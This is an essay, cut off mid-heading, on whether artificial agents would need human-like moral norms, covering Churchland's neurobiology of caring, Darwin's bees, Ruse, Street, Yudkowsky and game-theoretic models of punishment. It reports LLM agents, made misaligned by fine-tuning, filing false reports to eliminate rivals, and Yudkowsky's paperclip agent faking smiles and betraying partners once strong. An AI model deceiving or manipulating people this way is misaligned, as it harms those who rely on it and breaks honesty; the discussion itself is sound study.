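# Would Artificial Agents Need Moral Norms Like Human Ones?

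## What moral norms are and why machines might lack them

Moral norms are rules about how to treat one another that people in a society learn, mostly follow, and enforce against those who break them. Explanations of their origin usually start with the facts that people live in groups, do better when they cooperate, and spend years raising children who cannot look after themselves. An artificial intelligence has none of that history, and an intelligence from another planet might not have it either. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists have therefore asked whether such a mind would need moral norms, whether it would develop them anyway, and what it would have to contain to have them.

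In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated a lake where between four and twenty agents, each run by a language model, fish from a shared stock of 3,000. Every round, each agent decides how much to catch. The fish reproduce at a rate that depends on how many are left, so heavy fishing can wipe out the stock for everyone. The agents' instructions include rules adapted from a United Nations code for responsible fisheries. Each agent can see what the others caught and can report any of them. In the simplest version, a single report removes the accused agent, which earns nothing from then on.

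Suppose one agent sees another take far more than the rules allow. What would make it mind, and what would make it act? A person in a real fishing village might be angry, sorry for the neighbours who will go short, or worried about next year's catch, and any of these could lead them to complain.

Ye and Steinhardt's results show that an agent can evidently report a real cheat without anything like a villager's indignation. They made half the agents bad actors, some of them by training a language model further on bad medical advice and insecure computer code, which tends to make a model misbehave in unrelated settings too. These agents broke the fishing rules more often than the well-behaved ones, yet most of the reports they filed on the lake were accurate. When agents trained in the same way competed for attention on a simulated social network, or for customers among chatbot services, they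 filed many false reports, and the well-behaved agents lost their places nearly as fast as the bad ones. Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference to self-interest. An overfisher reduces everybody's catch, so each agent benefits from accusing the real culprit, whereas on a social network an agent gains from removing any rival, honest or not. Ye and Steinhardt infer this motive from a pattern of reports, and some agents don't fit the pattern. Those simply told to win at all costs filed many false reports on the lake as well.

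### The terms

A *norm* is a rule of behaviour that members of a group learn, mostly follow, and expect one another to follow. Those who break it risk disapproval or worse. The rule need not be written down. In *Dorcas Cummings Lecture* (2014), the philosopher Patricia Churchland gives the example of how close to stand to someone you have just met. Most people could not state the rule, but they notice when somebody breaks it.

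A *sanction* is a penalty that others impose on someone for breaking a norm. It can be as mild as a reproach or as harsh as removal from the lake. *Third-party punishment* is a sanction imposed by someone who was not a victim of the violation and who gives something up to impose it. An example is a passenger who tells off one stranger for bullying another on a train. Sanctions on the lake don't illustrate this well, because an overfisher harms everyone there.

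A *free rider* takes the benefits of cooperation without doing its part, like the agent that overfishes while the rest hold back. A *second-order free rider* cooperates but leaves the punishing to others, like an agent that keeps to its quota but never reports anybody because reporting is troublesome or risky.

*Caring* means being moved to act by how another is faring, for that other's sake. A nurse who stays after her shift to comfort a frightened patient cares in this sense, but not if she stays only because an inspector is watching, even though the patient may never know the difference. Philosophers who write on care distinguish the inner state from the behaviour it motivates, and *Caring animals and care ethics* follows them in calling the state "caring about" and the behaviour "caring for". *Mind modelling* is predicting what another thinks, feels or will do. It can occur without caring,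 as when a con artist predicts how a victim will react in order to cheat them.

A learning machine's *reward function*, the rule that scores outcomes, strongly shapes what the machine comes to pursue. If designers train a fishing agent on a score that counts only its own catch, it will learn restraint only to the extent that restraint brings it more fish.

A *moral agent* is a being that can act rightly or wrongly and that others can hold to account for its actions. A *moral patient* is a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. A healthy adult is both, while a newborn baby is only a patient. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction and cautions that when people rate a model's moral answers highly, this is evidence about the answers and does not yet show that the model is a moral agent. An agent's *moral circle* is the set of beings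 it treats as moral patients. On the lake, it might include the other agents, the people who eat the fish, or the fish.

Machines could have norms "like human ones" in two senses. They might hold the same norms people hold, such as not lying about one's catch (*transfer of content*), or they might have a system that does for them what norms do for people, whatever its rules say (*transfer of function*). Either can happen without the other. An agent may be able to recite the fishing code word for word in a group where nobody follows it. Conversely, Ye and Steinhardt found that reporting worked better once they kept a running score of each agent's reliability and lowered it more steeply for repeated false reports. This scoring doesn't resemble blame or remorse, but it serves some of the same purposes as reputation in a village.

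### Churchland's account of where morality comes from

Churchland (2015) makes the leading case for tying morality to social life and the care of infants. In *The Neurobiological Platform for Moral Values*, she argues that what people call morality depends on four interlocking brain processes. The first is caring, which hormones support and which develops in the young through their parents' care. The second is learning local practices through reward and punishment, imitation, trial and error, and analogy. The third is recognising what others feel and want, and the fourth is solving social problems, such as how to share out a poor catch. She thinks other animals have all four, and that the growth of the front of the brain probably developed them further in humans.

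Churchland traces the origin of caring to warm-blooded animals' need for food. In *2016 AAAS Induction* (2020), the text of a speech to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, she says that these animals could forage at night, when their cold-blooded competitors were sluggish, but had to eat ten times as much, gram for gram. Being able to learn greatly helps an animal under that pressure. But brains that learn a lot after birth have to be unfinished at birth, so the young are helpless and need to be fed and guarded. On her account, natural selection met this need by modifying circuits that already existed for self-preservation, so that "the ambit of me extended to me-and-mine". A mother rat looks after her pups' food and safety much as she looks after her own, and both mother and pups find separation painful and reunion pleasurable.

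Churchland next argues that further genetic changes, small beside the first, extended concern beyond mothers and infants to mates, kin, friends and sometimes strangers. She relies largely on studies of the hormone oxytocin in other mammals. In the 2014 lecture, she acknowledges a gap in this account, since a general liking for company may be a by-product of the bond between mates or may need its own receptors and genes. In The Montreal Review's *What neuroscience tells us about morality*, she describes a widening circle of concern that can reach business contacts and strangers, "though less intensely".

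Norms develop after these attachments form. Approval from others feels good and disapproval feels bad, so a young animal that is attached to its group picks up the group's ways, often without noticing, and develops something like a conscience in the process. She summarizes this in *Book Excerpt from Conscience* as "attachment begets caring, and caring begets morality". Explicit rules come late. In the 2014 lecture, she suggests that groups began to need them when they grew much beyond 150 members and people no longer all knew one another. If that is right, a designer who gives a machine a list of rules has supplied what developed last in people, without the attachment, caring and conscience that the rules depend on.

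A machine might have some of the four processes but not all. Language models learn a great deal about human practices and minds from text, and they solve problems. But no model was ever an infant whose survival depended on being loved, and none descends from parents who left more offspring because they were devoted. Pope Leo XIV appeals to a related absence in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his encyclical on AI, where he writes that AI systems "do not mature through relationships" and have no moral conscience (quoted in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Don't dethrone consciousness*).

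Machines lack the evolutionary history that led mammals to care, but this does not prove that they cannot care, since engineers may have other ways to produce caring. Churchland herself did not rule out a conscience in machines when asked about it in a 2020 interview, TechTalks' *Will artificial intelligence have a conscience?* Feelings of reward and punishment are essential for animals to learn, she said, but this may not be true of artificial networks: "We just don't know." A network clearly does not need proteins or membranes to produce complicated results, and she could not tell how much else it might do without. She thought it might need something like emotions, which engineers could perhaps build in. She said she had "no data" to show that an intelligent network must copy particular circuits of the brain's reward system.

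That last remark is only about intelligence. Language models have since gone a long way towards showing that a network can be intelligent without a mammal's circuits, but her answer leaves open whether it can care without them. Even in humans, Churchland (2019) concedes in *The Nature of Moral Motivation*, nobody understands well how the reward system and knowledge of norms combine so that a person knows to tell a lie in one situation and not in another. An engineer who wanted to copy the mechanism would therefore have no complete description to work from.

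Her examples also allow for cooperation without caring. In the Yukon, she says, a raven that spots a grizzly bear with a fresh caribou will fetch a wolf pack, which drives off the bear. Once the wolves have settled down to eat, the raven fetches other ravens, and they harass the wolves until the wolves leave. The wolves are attached to one another, and so are the ravens, but the two species cooperate without any bond between them because the arrangement benefits both. A group of artificial agents might achieve a lot through similar arrangements, though it is hard to see a norm in this one, since neither side seems to expect anything of the other once the meat is gone.

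*Questioning origins* (Hufendiek, 2025) compares Churchland's view that morality starts with caring to two rivals. The philosopher Philip Kitcher thinks natural altruism is too partial to keep the peace in larger groups, because people favour those closest to them, so morality proper begins as a practice for correcting altruism's failures. The psychologist Michael Tomasello thinks the decisive step came when partners in a joint task began to regard one another as equally deserving. Hufendiek thinks the three disagree mainly about which abilities make a creature moral, rather than about what happened in prehistory. Each combines a value judgement about those abilities with a claim about causes, and no neutral definition is available to settle the value judgement.

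The disagreement matters for machines because each account would require something different of them. On Churchland's view, a builder who wants a moral machine has to find a way to make it care. On Tomasello's, the machine must treat its partners as equals, which is more demanding in one way, because affection isn't enough, but perhaps easier to program. Kitcher's view has the odd consequence that morality would have less to repair in an agent built to have no favourites. Researchers probably can't settle whether a machine "has morality" in general, but they can test whether it keeps rules, punishes those who break them, and helps others when it gains nothing by doing so.

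### Moral machines without moral minds

Even if the agent on the lake did all of that, it would still be unclear what kind of thing it was. James Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) sorts machines into four levels of ethical agency. At the lowest level are machines whose actions merely have ethical effects, such as a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Next are machines with built-in safeguards, such as a cash dispenser that checks the balance before paying out. The top two levels are the important ones. An *explicit ethical agent* applies general principles to particular situations and resolves conflicts between principles reasonably. A *full ethical agent* does the same and also has consciousness, free will and thoughts that are really about something, as a normal adult does.

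Moor advised robot builders to aim for explicit agents and leave full agents to speculation. He argued that a chess program plays well without consciousness, and that in ethics, too, what matters is that the machine gets the right information and processes it acceptably. Similarly, he suggested that a robot without feelings could understand people by inference, using a stored theory of human needs and a list of outward signs. His design would model people's minds without caring about them. The chess comparison is persuasive about judgement but less helpful about motive, because programmers give a chess program the aim of winning, while how a machine would acquire the aim of treating others well is the question in dispute.

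Steve Torrance, in *Will Robots Need Their Own Ethics?* (2009), asked instead who has obligations to whom. He distinguished a *moral producer*, which has duties towards the moral community, from a *moral consumer*, which is owed them. These are close to the moral agent and the moral patient, and Torrance argued that a being can be one without being the other. People may have duties to chickens, which have none in return. A robot soldier that decides for itself whom to shoot might be responsible for the decision while feeling nothing and having no claim to kind treatment. For readers who doubt that an unfeeling machine can be responsible for anything, Torrance proposed a fallback called "paraethics", a working set of quasi-moral expectations about how robots treat people and one another. He thought it worth having even if no robot is ever a genuine moral producer, which comes very close to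 asking for transfer of function.

Language models have revived the argument. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) denies that they are moral agents of any kind. He argues that responsibility requires a being that acts for reasons and owns its actions as commitments, and that a model drawing its next word at random from a set of probabilities has not chosen anything. In *Black Box Deployed*, Brophy (2025) agrees that the models lack moral agency but thinks older tests such as Moor's suit them badly, because those tests depend on a machine's inner reasoning, which nobody can reliably read off a language model. He would judge the models by what they do, on ten criteria that include sensitivity to context and openness to correction. Brophy's approach is more usable for deciding whether to deploy a system, but it can miss differences in motive. In the lake example, an accurate report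 from an agent that cares about the group looks exactly like one from an agent protecting its own catch, until that agent's interests conflict with the group's.

Philosophers may never agree on whether a machine could be a full ethical agent, but evidence can help answer three narrower questions. Does a group of artificial agents need anything like moral norms, or would self-interest and good record-keeping be enough to stop them from overfishing a shared lake? If the group does need such norms, what must each agent have in order to follow them, and does that include caring? If the agents did care, would their concern cover one another, the people they work for, or also beings that their designers never had in mind?

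## Thought experiments about bees, aliens and machines without sympathy

We know of no intelligent moral species other than our own, so philosophers and biologists have imagined some. Their examples include people who live like bees, people who descend from something like termites, a society whose members hate one another on principle, and a machine whose only goal is paperclips. These examples can help us work out whether features that usually occur together in people, such as having a conscience and thinking murder wrong, could occur separately, but not how likely any such being is.

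### Darwin's bees

Charles Darwin, in *The Descent of Man* (1871), argued that any animal with strong social instincts would "inevitably acquire a moral sense or conscience" once its intellect came close to ours. Social instincts make an animal enjoy the company of its fellows, feel some sympathy for them and help them. Suppose such an animal also has a good memory, and once gave in to hunger and neglected a companion. Afterwards the hunger is gone and hard to recall vividly, but the social instinct remains unsatisfied, and the animal feels bad whenever it thinks back. Language then lets the group express how it wants each member to behave, and habit strengthens obedience.

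Darwin argued that conscience comes from lasting social instincts plus intellect, and that these instincts differ between species, so another intelligent social species would have a conscience but perhaps not ours. If people lived under exactly the conditions of hive bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. Worker bees do kill the drones, and queens kill their daughter queens, because, Darwin thought, natural selection favoured whatever served the hive. People living this way would still feel remorse, but presumably for sparing a brother rather than for killing him.

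Darwin uses the word "reared" to explain how the bee-people came to be this way, which is a little misleading. Hive conditions would have to act on a human child's ancestors for many generations to give her a worker bee's instincts, and just bringing her up in a hive would not do so.

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected in 1872 that a "superior bee" would look for a milder way to control the population. Darwin replied that many human societies had controlled theirs by killing infant girls, so intelligence was no guarantee of mildness. This is fair, but people have also come to condemn infanticide, some of them after arguing about it, and Darwin's reply doesn't rule out that clever bees would do the same. Another critic, Frances Power Cobbe, complained that Darwin had reversed the principles of social duty. He answered that she had overlooked that the bees' instincts served the good of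 the community.

Darwin's conclusion covers only social animals. He classed lions and tigers as unsocial and thought they feel sympathy only for their own young. An intelligent machine without any lasting social inclination would lack the basis for this kind of conscience. If its most persistent drive were to make money for its owner, it might look back on its past actions with something like regret, but only about money.

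### Ruse and Wilson's aliens

The philosopher Michael Ruse and the biologist Edward O. Wilson turned Darwin's example into a general claim about intelligent life. In *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science* (1986), they reason roughly as follows:

1. People's basic moral convictions come from inherited biases in the way the mind develops.
2. Natural selection produced those biases under the particular conditions in which our ancestors lived.
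3. An intelligent species elsewhere would have had other ancestors and other conditions.
4. So its basic moral convictions would probably differ from ours, and nobody could translate one code into the other.

Ruse and Wilson imagine aliens who consider cannibalism, incest, killing parents and eating one another's faeces highly moral. The main evidence they offer for inherited moral biases concerns incest. Children who live in close contact before the age of about six do not form strong sexual bonds with each other later, even if they are unrelated and their elders want them to marry. Researchers found this among children from different families in Israeli kibbutzim, and in Chinese households that brought up a son's future wife alongside him. Ruse and Wilson think the incest taboo grew out of this inhibition.

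This is reasonable evidence that human minds have particular moral leanings, and it makes it plausible that other minds would have different ones. It does not show that the two codes would have nothing in common. Ruse and Wilson trace cooperation to two general mechanisms, helping relatives who share one's genes and helping those who are likely to help in return. Neither mechanism is specific to apes or to life on the savanna. Aliens who evolved under both might have recognisable rules about debts and cheating, even if their eating habits disgusted us. The examples of alien morality are nearly all about food, sex and family, where differences between bodies matter most. Artificial agents have no biological relatives, but they can return favours.

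Ruse (1986), in *Evolutionary Ethics*, discusses an objection of this sort. When termites moult, they lose parasites that they need for digestion, and they have to eat each other's faeces to get them back. Ruse suggests that if humans had evolved similarly, eating faeces might be among our highest duties. A follower of Immanuel Kant, who held that morality binds every rational being, could reply that these humans would just be obeying the familiar rule against suicide in an unusual way.

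Ruse imagines beings with superbrains who calculate at every turn whether helping someone will benefit them. They would cooperate when it did, but they would feel no obligations, so reason alone doesn't produce morality. He also imagines a society of "pure haters", who think they *ought* to hate one another. Each knows that the rest hate him, so they deal warily and may end up with rules about liberty much like ours. Ruse denies that these would be moral rules, because the haters follow them only out of self-interest. That seems right about their motives, but the haters could still have norms, with human-like rules and working enforcement, without caring about one another.

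Ruse's superbrains may be a better guide to machines than he had reason to expect. He thinks humans did not evolve such brains because they would need too many biological resources and be too slow. By the time someone with a superbrain had decided whether to save a child from a speeding bus, it would be too late. Nor did humans evolve to cooperate automatically, as ants do, because automatic behaviour can't adjust when circumstances change, and a human takes far more effort to raise than an ant. Moral feeling was a compromise between calculation and automatic behaviour. A machine that can do the calculation in milliseconds has less use for this shortcut, so one reason people have moral feelings may not apply to it. But Ruse gives these feelings another function that faster calculation doesn't replace. They make people punish a cheat because he is bad, without first working out whether they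 would benefit from punishing him.

### Could a moral system be radically different?

The historian of science Robert Richards disagrees with Ruse about the aliens. In *The Fermi Paradox in Evolutionary Ethics*, he accepts that human morality results from an evolved capacity, but argues that a radically different moral system is impossible and that we cannot even coherently conceive of one.

A distinction Richards drew decades earlier, in *Justification Through Biological Faith* (1986), helps to explain this. He separates a "moral syntax", the evolved urge to protect and promote the welfare of the community, from a "moral semantics", a culture's beliefs about who belongs to the community and what is good for them. On his account, an act is moral only if the agent means it to serve the community. It would follow that any alien code that deserved to be called moral must tell its followers to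 serve their community, and so must resemble ours in this basic respect. Richards accepts even that an Inca priest who sacrifices a virgin every year for the community's sake acts morally, because the priest's motive is right even if his beliefs are not.

The conclusion follows, but mostly from the definition of "moral". Darwin's bee-people meet that definition because they kill their brothers for the good of the hive. Ruse and Richards could agree on everything the bees do and disagree only about whether to call their morality radically different. The argument also gives no reason to expect that an alien or a machine would have a morality at all. An agent with no urge to serve any community would not be a counterexample to Richards's claim, because he would not count it as moral.

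In a 2019 review of *The Cambridge Handbook of Evolutionary Ethics*, Eduardo Frajman complains that neither of the book's editors seriously considers a moral system that is incompatible with ours but fits what we know of human evolution. Such a system would not be hard to find. People evolved to cooperate within their own groups and to be wary of outsiders, or aggressive towards them, and nothing in that history makes it self-evident that everyone has equal rights.

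Holmes Rolston, an environmental philosopher, is more optimistic about what we might share with aliens. In *Terrestrial and extraterrestrial altruism*, he argues that human brains evolved on Earth but have discovered things that are true everywhere. An alien chemist, for example, would have to balance the same equations. A belief that comes from an evolved brain can therefore be true beyond Earth, and Rolston thinks this may apply to ethics as much as to chemistry. He suggests that we might ask aliens whether one should tell the truth, keep promises and be just, rather than asking them about the value of pi. He thinks the Golden Rule, to treat others as you would have them treat you, may be as universal as the theory of relativity.

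The comparison does show that we can't conclude morality is local just because it evolved. It gives less reason to think that aliens would agree with us, because a chemist who gets the equations wrong will see experiments fail, while it is not obvious what would go wrong for an alien who had never heard of the Golden Rule. The need for truth-telling is clearer. If members of a species usually lied to one another, they would have no reason to listen, and their language would be of little use. Any group that relies on communication therefore needs a good deal of honesty among its members, though they could still lie to outsiders. The Golden Rule would fit almost any species because what it requires depends on the follower's own preferences, so a termite-person who followed it would serve his guests the food he liked himself.

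Rolston also imagines visitors from space who enslave humans to build a space station. He writes that we would appeal to universal rights and think the visitors morally backward if they ignored us. No doubt we would, but our reaction is evidence only about us. His more helpful point is that norms have to suit the lives of those who hold them: there must be an ethic about murder where killing is possible, and one about sex where agents have sexes. By the same reasoning, agents that could restore themselves from a backup might treat killing as a minor offence and need strict rules about who may copy whom.

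### Street's dilemma and the appeal to reason

If there are moral truths that hold for every species, evolved creatures need some way to find them. Ruse (1984), in *Evolution and Morality*, argues that such truths would make no difference to what we believe. He imagines two universes that are identical except that only one contains an objective morality. Humans evolve the same moral beliefs in both, so he concludes that the objective morality is redundant. Ruse (2020), in *Building blocks of morality*, returns to Darwin's bees and asks how we could be certain that true morality does not require sisters to kill their brothers.

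Sharon Street gave this worry its best-known form in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She argues against realists, who believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. Natural selection has greatly influenced what people value, and Street asks how that influence is related to the moral truths. If the two are unrelated, our values could be close to the truth only by an astonishing coincidence. If the realist answers that selection favoured ancestors who could perceive moral truths, Street thinks this is poor science, because there is a simpler explanation. Parents who felt that they ought to look after their children left more descendants, whether or not the feeling was true. She concludes that realism is false and that value depends on the attitudes of those who value things.

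Many realists reply that reason can correct the attitudes evolution gave us. The philosopher William FitzPatrick, whom Frajman quotes, argues that people can step back from their evolved dispositions and judge them by their best idea of what is worthwhile. Other realists point to mathematics, where humans discovered truths that did not help their ancestors survive. Street answers that we can judge some of our values only by relying on others, which evolution has also influenced. The comparison with mathematics also seems too weak to support the realists, because moral arguments resolve disagreements much less often than proofs do.

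Erik Wielenberg, another realist, responds to Street's point that morality would look very different to lions, bonobos or social insects. According to Utopia or Dystopia's *Would AI and Aliens be moral in a godless universe?* (2015), he answers that humans can perceive moral truth because of their unusually long childhood, and that lions and bonobos lack the nuclear family. If that is correct, a machine that never had a childhood can't perceive moral truth either. FitzPatrick's version is more promising for machines, because a machine might be able to reflect, but it would still have to be moved by its conclusions. People who reason their way to the view that slavery is wrong usually have some concern for others already, whereas a machine without that concern could reach the same conclusion and do nothing about it.

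The philosopher Regina Rini applies the disagreement to robots in her essay *Raising Good Robots* (2017). She contrasts a Celestial view, on which any sufficiently good reasoner can grasp moral truth, whatever it is made of, with an Organic view, on which morality grows out of the particular needs and history of human beings. If the Organic view is right, human morality suits creatures who live human lives, and a robot with a very different life may have no good reason to adopt it. Rini therefore argues against simply imposing our morality on robots.

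Her argument is strongest when applied to how robots should treat one another. But robots that work among people share at least part of human life, so people can reasonably insist that they follow some rules, much as foreign drivers are expected to drive on the local side of the road.

### Understanding without sympathy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, asks in *Sympathetic Minds* (2009) what a machine would need in order to understand people. By empathy he means predicting another mind by putting one's own into a similar state, which is one form of mind modelling. By sympathy he means smiling when another smiles and hurting when another hurts. His argument has four steps:

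1. A human brain is too complicated for people to have worked out from scratch how one behaves. They can predict one another because each of them has a similar brain and can make it imitate the other person's.
2. Once our ancestors could do this, it was a short step to sharing the feelings they imitated. Natural selection favoured the change because it led them to help relatives, and later allies, in all sorts of situations.
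3. A computer program doesn't have to use itself as the model. It can build a separate model of a person, using whatever methods work best, and keep it apart from its own goals.
4. So an artificial mind could understand people without feeling anything for them.

Yudkowsky's example is an agent that always chooses the action it expects to produce the most paperclips. As long as it is too weak to get its way by force, it has to deal with humans, so it learns how they react. It might display a smile because people are friendlier to something that smiles. Yudkowsky suggests imagining yourself as a machine with levers, some of which produce coins while others fire a bullet, to get a sense of how the agent would regard humans.

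Darwin's discussion of sympathy makes the step from imitating feelings to sharing them look harder. Adam Smith and Alexander Bain had proposed that seeing someone cold or hungry revives our own memories of cold and hunger, and that we help partly to relieve our own discomfort. Darwin objected that this doesn't explain why the suffering of someone we love moves us so much more than a stranger's. Anyone hoping to build a caring machine by copying the human mechanism faces another difficulty, because an agent that shares another's pain and only wants to be rid of it can look away instead of helping.

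The rest of the argument is persuasive, but it shows only that understanding can occur without sympathy. Yudkowsky had in mind an agent that keeps its goal separate from its knowledge of people. The two are less separate in language models, because they learn by predicting human writing, much of which is sympathetic, and the same network then produces their behaviour. Experiments are needed to find out whether they care about anyone as a result.

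An agent without sympathy might still be tolerable to live alongside if it kept its word. Yudkowsky accepts that unsympathetic aliens might honour a treaty out of "calculated fear of reprisal", though they would see us only as means to an end. Some commenters on the essay thought he had conceded too little. One argued that merciless aliens could still be honest and stick to a deal, because they would need something to hold their own society together, perhaps a code of clan honour or a kind of selfish ethics.

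In reply, Yudkowsky agreed that they might well evolve an instinct to keep promises. He thought even the paperclip agent might cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. It would cooperate if it believed its partner could predict its choice, since a partner who foresaw betrayal would betray it too.

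The commenters disagreed about how far to trust the paperclip agent. Some expected it to betray its partners as soon as it was strong enough. Others thought an agent of roughly human strength would be as useful a trading partner as a human. Both could be right, because the agent's reasons for keeping a bargain change with the balance of power. An alien with an instinct for honour might keep a bargain even after it became the stronger party. The self-interested agents on Ye and Steinhardt's simulated lake were useful to their neighbours in the same conditional way as the paperclip agent. Bargains also do little for those too weak to retaliate, a case David Hume raised in the eighteenth century.

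Another commenter described a species organised like an ant colony, with a single breeder. Its workers would have no more independence than the cells of a liver, so they would have no conflicts of interest for norms to settle. A thousand copies of one program that all pursued exactly the same goal might be similar. They could still make mistakes and need coordination, but none would have a motive to cheat.

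### Building or evolving a moral machine

David Davenport, a computer scientist, argues in *Moral Mechanisms* (2014) that human biology places no limit on artificial moral agents. He holds that moral behaviour is about the well-being of a social group, whatever its members are made of. If thinking is a form of computation, as he believes, a machine could do any moral thinking that a person can. Our biology still explains where our idea of morality came from and affects how we reason about it.

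Some people don't accept that thinking is computation. Even if it is, Davenport's conclusion is compatible with everything Yudkowsky wrote, because the paperclip agent might understand very well what is good for a group and have no interest in bringing it about.

Zachary Gudmunsen, a philosopher, thinks that the most promising way to get artificial moral agents is to evolve them. The approach is attractive because evolution has already produced moral creatures without anyone having to write down what morality is. But Ruse's account suggests that selection for cooperation can also produce automatic cooperators like ants, or calculators who feel no obligation. Which of them evolves depends on the disadvantages of each, and in an artificial population the experimenter controls many of these. Selection might well favour the calculators if computation uses few resources. And if a conscience did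 evolve, its demands would suit the conditions in which the agents had evolved, as with Darwin's bees, including any conditions that the experimenter had overlooked.

There is therefore little reason to expect machines to arrive at human norms on their own. The most likely exceptions are honesty and promise-keeping within the group, because agents that need to communicate and trade can hardly do so without them. Machines would more plausibly need *some* system that serves the same function as norms, at least where they have different aims, depend on one another, and can make cheats worse off for cheating. Under those conditions, Ruse's haters and Yudkowsky's aliens would both have reason to keep rules, even if they cared about no one. The strength of that reason depends on how often the agents meet, how reliably they catch cheats, and how much they lose by punishing them, none of which thought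 experiments establish.

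## Mathematical models of when a group needs caring and punishment

Biologists and economists use games to study how often agents must meet and how much they may lose by punishing others. Each player chooses an action and receives a *payoff*, a number that stands for money, offspring or some other measure of success. The players have no feelings, and a player "helps" when its action lowers its own payoff and raises another's. The results therefore apply to machines as well as animals, if the machines' situation fits the assumptions. We can add caring afterwards as an extra term.

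### Relatives and repeat encounters

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours helping a relative. His condition, which biologists call Hamilton's rule, is

rB > C

where C is the cost to the helper and B the benefit to the relative, both counted in offspring. Relatedness, r, is roughly the chance that the two share a particular gene because they inherited it from the same ancestor. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. A gene that leads an animal to give up one offspring for a sibling's sake will spread if the sibling gains more than two, but a cousin would have to gain more than eight.

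The rule helps to explain Darwin's bees. Male bees have no father and only half the usual set of chromosomes, so a worker shares more of her genes with a full sister (3/4) than she would with a daughter (1/2). As Ruse (2000) explains in *Can a Darwinian Be a Christian?*, she therefore passes on more of her genes by raising fertile sisters than by raising fertile daughters. He warns against confusing this biological "altruism" with the moral kind, since an ant can be altruistic in the biological sense without any concern for others. Hamilton's rule gives the conditions under which helping spreads, and caring is only one of the mechanisms that could produce the help.

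In an experiment in Papua New Guinea, people gave up as much as the recipients gained, and the recipients were not their twins. Choi and Bowles (2007) point out in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* that giving on these terms would not evolve even between identical twins, whose genetic relatedness is r = 1.

Unrelated players need another reason to help. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma a player who betrays a cooperator scores T = 5, two cooperators score R = 3 each, two betrayers score P = 1 each, and a betrayed cooperator scores 0. After each round, the players meet again with probability w. Each player cooperates until the other betrays, then always betrays.

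A player that keeps cooperating can expect R + wR + w²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − w). A player that betrays at once gets T in the first round and P in every later one, or T + wP/(1 − w). Cooperating is at least as good if

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

which here is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. At exactly 0.5, both plans are worth 6. If the chance of meeting again is 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and betraying only 14. This makes cooperation possible, but not certain, because two players who each expect betrayal will go on betraying however often they meet. The strategy is also very unforgiving. A single accidental betrayal ends the cooperation for good.

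Reputation can support cooperation between players who don't meet repeatedly. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) gives a similar condition for helping strangers: the chance of knowing another player's reputation must exceed what the helper loses divided by what the recipient gains. If the helper loses 1 and the recipient gains 4, a chance of just over one in four is enough. Artificial agents with a shared, accurate log of past behaviour could easily meet that condition.

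In a larger group, withdrawing cooperation to punish a cheat also hurts the innocent. If one of twenty fishing agents takes too much, for example, the rest can retaliate by overfishing too, but this harms all of them. *Why People Punish Defectors* (Henrich and Boyd, 2001) reports that models of this kind of retaliation predict cooperation is unlikely to evolve in groups of more than about ten unless the members are close relatives. A penalty aimed only at the cheat spares the others, but someone has to bear the burden of imposing it.

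### A public goods game

Four players receive 20 units each and decide how much to put into a common pot. Each unit in the pot returns 0.4 units to every player, including those who put nothing in. If all four contribute everything, the pot holds 80 and each earns 80 × 0.4 = 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If three contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the pot holds 60, so the three contributors earn 24 each, while the free rider earns 24 plus the 20 it kept, or 44.

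A player gets back 0.4 of each unit it contributes, a loss of 0.6, so it ends up with 12 more by free riding than by contributing, whatever the others do. But each unit contributed produces 1.6 for the group as a whole.

Next, any player can spend 1 unit to reduce another player's total by 3. If each contributor spends 2, the free rider loses 18 and ends with 26, and the three punishers end with 22 each. The free rider would have earned 32 by contributing, so it has reason to contribute next time. But a contributor who spends nothing on punishment ends with 24 rather than 22. The table shows what happens as fewer contributors punish.

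| Contributors who punish | Free rider earns | Each punisher earns | Each contributor who doesn't punish earns | Free rider's gain over contributing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26 | 22 | – | −6 |
| 2 | 32 | 22 | 24 | 0 |
| 1 | 38 | 22 | 24 | 6 |
| 0 | 44 | – | 24 | 12 |

This example shows second-order free riding, since every contributor wants the free rider to start contributing but would rather leave the punishing to the other two. Even when all three punish, the free rider finishes the round 4 units ahead of them. A player that works out its own best reply to that punishment would stop free riding, but one that copies whoever earned the most would start. The same penalty can therefore work on agents that plan and fail on agents that imitate the highest earner, or on a population in which the highest earners leave the most copies.

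Self-interest can solve the problem if the group is small and keeps playing. A contributor acting alone could spend 5 units to bring the free rider down to 29, less than the 32 it could have had by contributing. If the free rider then contributes, the punisher earns 8 more in every later round, so it recovers the 5 units after one round. This helps explain the accurate reports on Ye and Steinhardt's lake. Discover's *Why punishment is worth it in the end* reports that players in a laboratory game with groups of three also ended up better off in the long run if they could punish.

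A punisher gains much less in a group of 100. Suppose each contributed unit still creates 1.6 units in total, so each player gets 0.016. Deterring one free rider now takes 7 units and brings the punisher only 0.32 a round, so the punisher would need 22 more rounds to break even. By then someone else may well have punished the free rider.

Caring can be added to the model by having a player count each unit that another player gains as worth a fraction *a* of a unit of its own. In the group of four, contributing a unit loses the player 0.6 and brings the other three a total of 1.2, so it will contribute without any threat of punishment if 1.2*a* is greater than 0.6, or *a* is above 0.5. This is Hamilton's rule with caring in place of relatedness, and full siblings, whose relatedness is 0.5, would just break even. In the group of 100, the threshold rises only to about 0.62. Caring therefore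 works much better than self-interested punishment in large groups if the players care enough, but few people care about each of 99 strangers more than half as much as they care about themselves.

Caring also makes punishment harder. A player with *a* = 0.5 that spends 1 unit to take 3 from a free rider counts the free rider's loss as 1.5 of its own, for a total loss of 2.5. It may still punish for the sake of the others, but it will need to be more confident that the punishment will work.

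### Who punishes those who don't punish?

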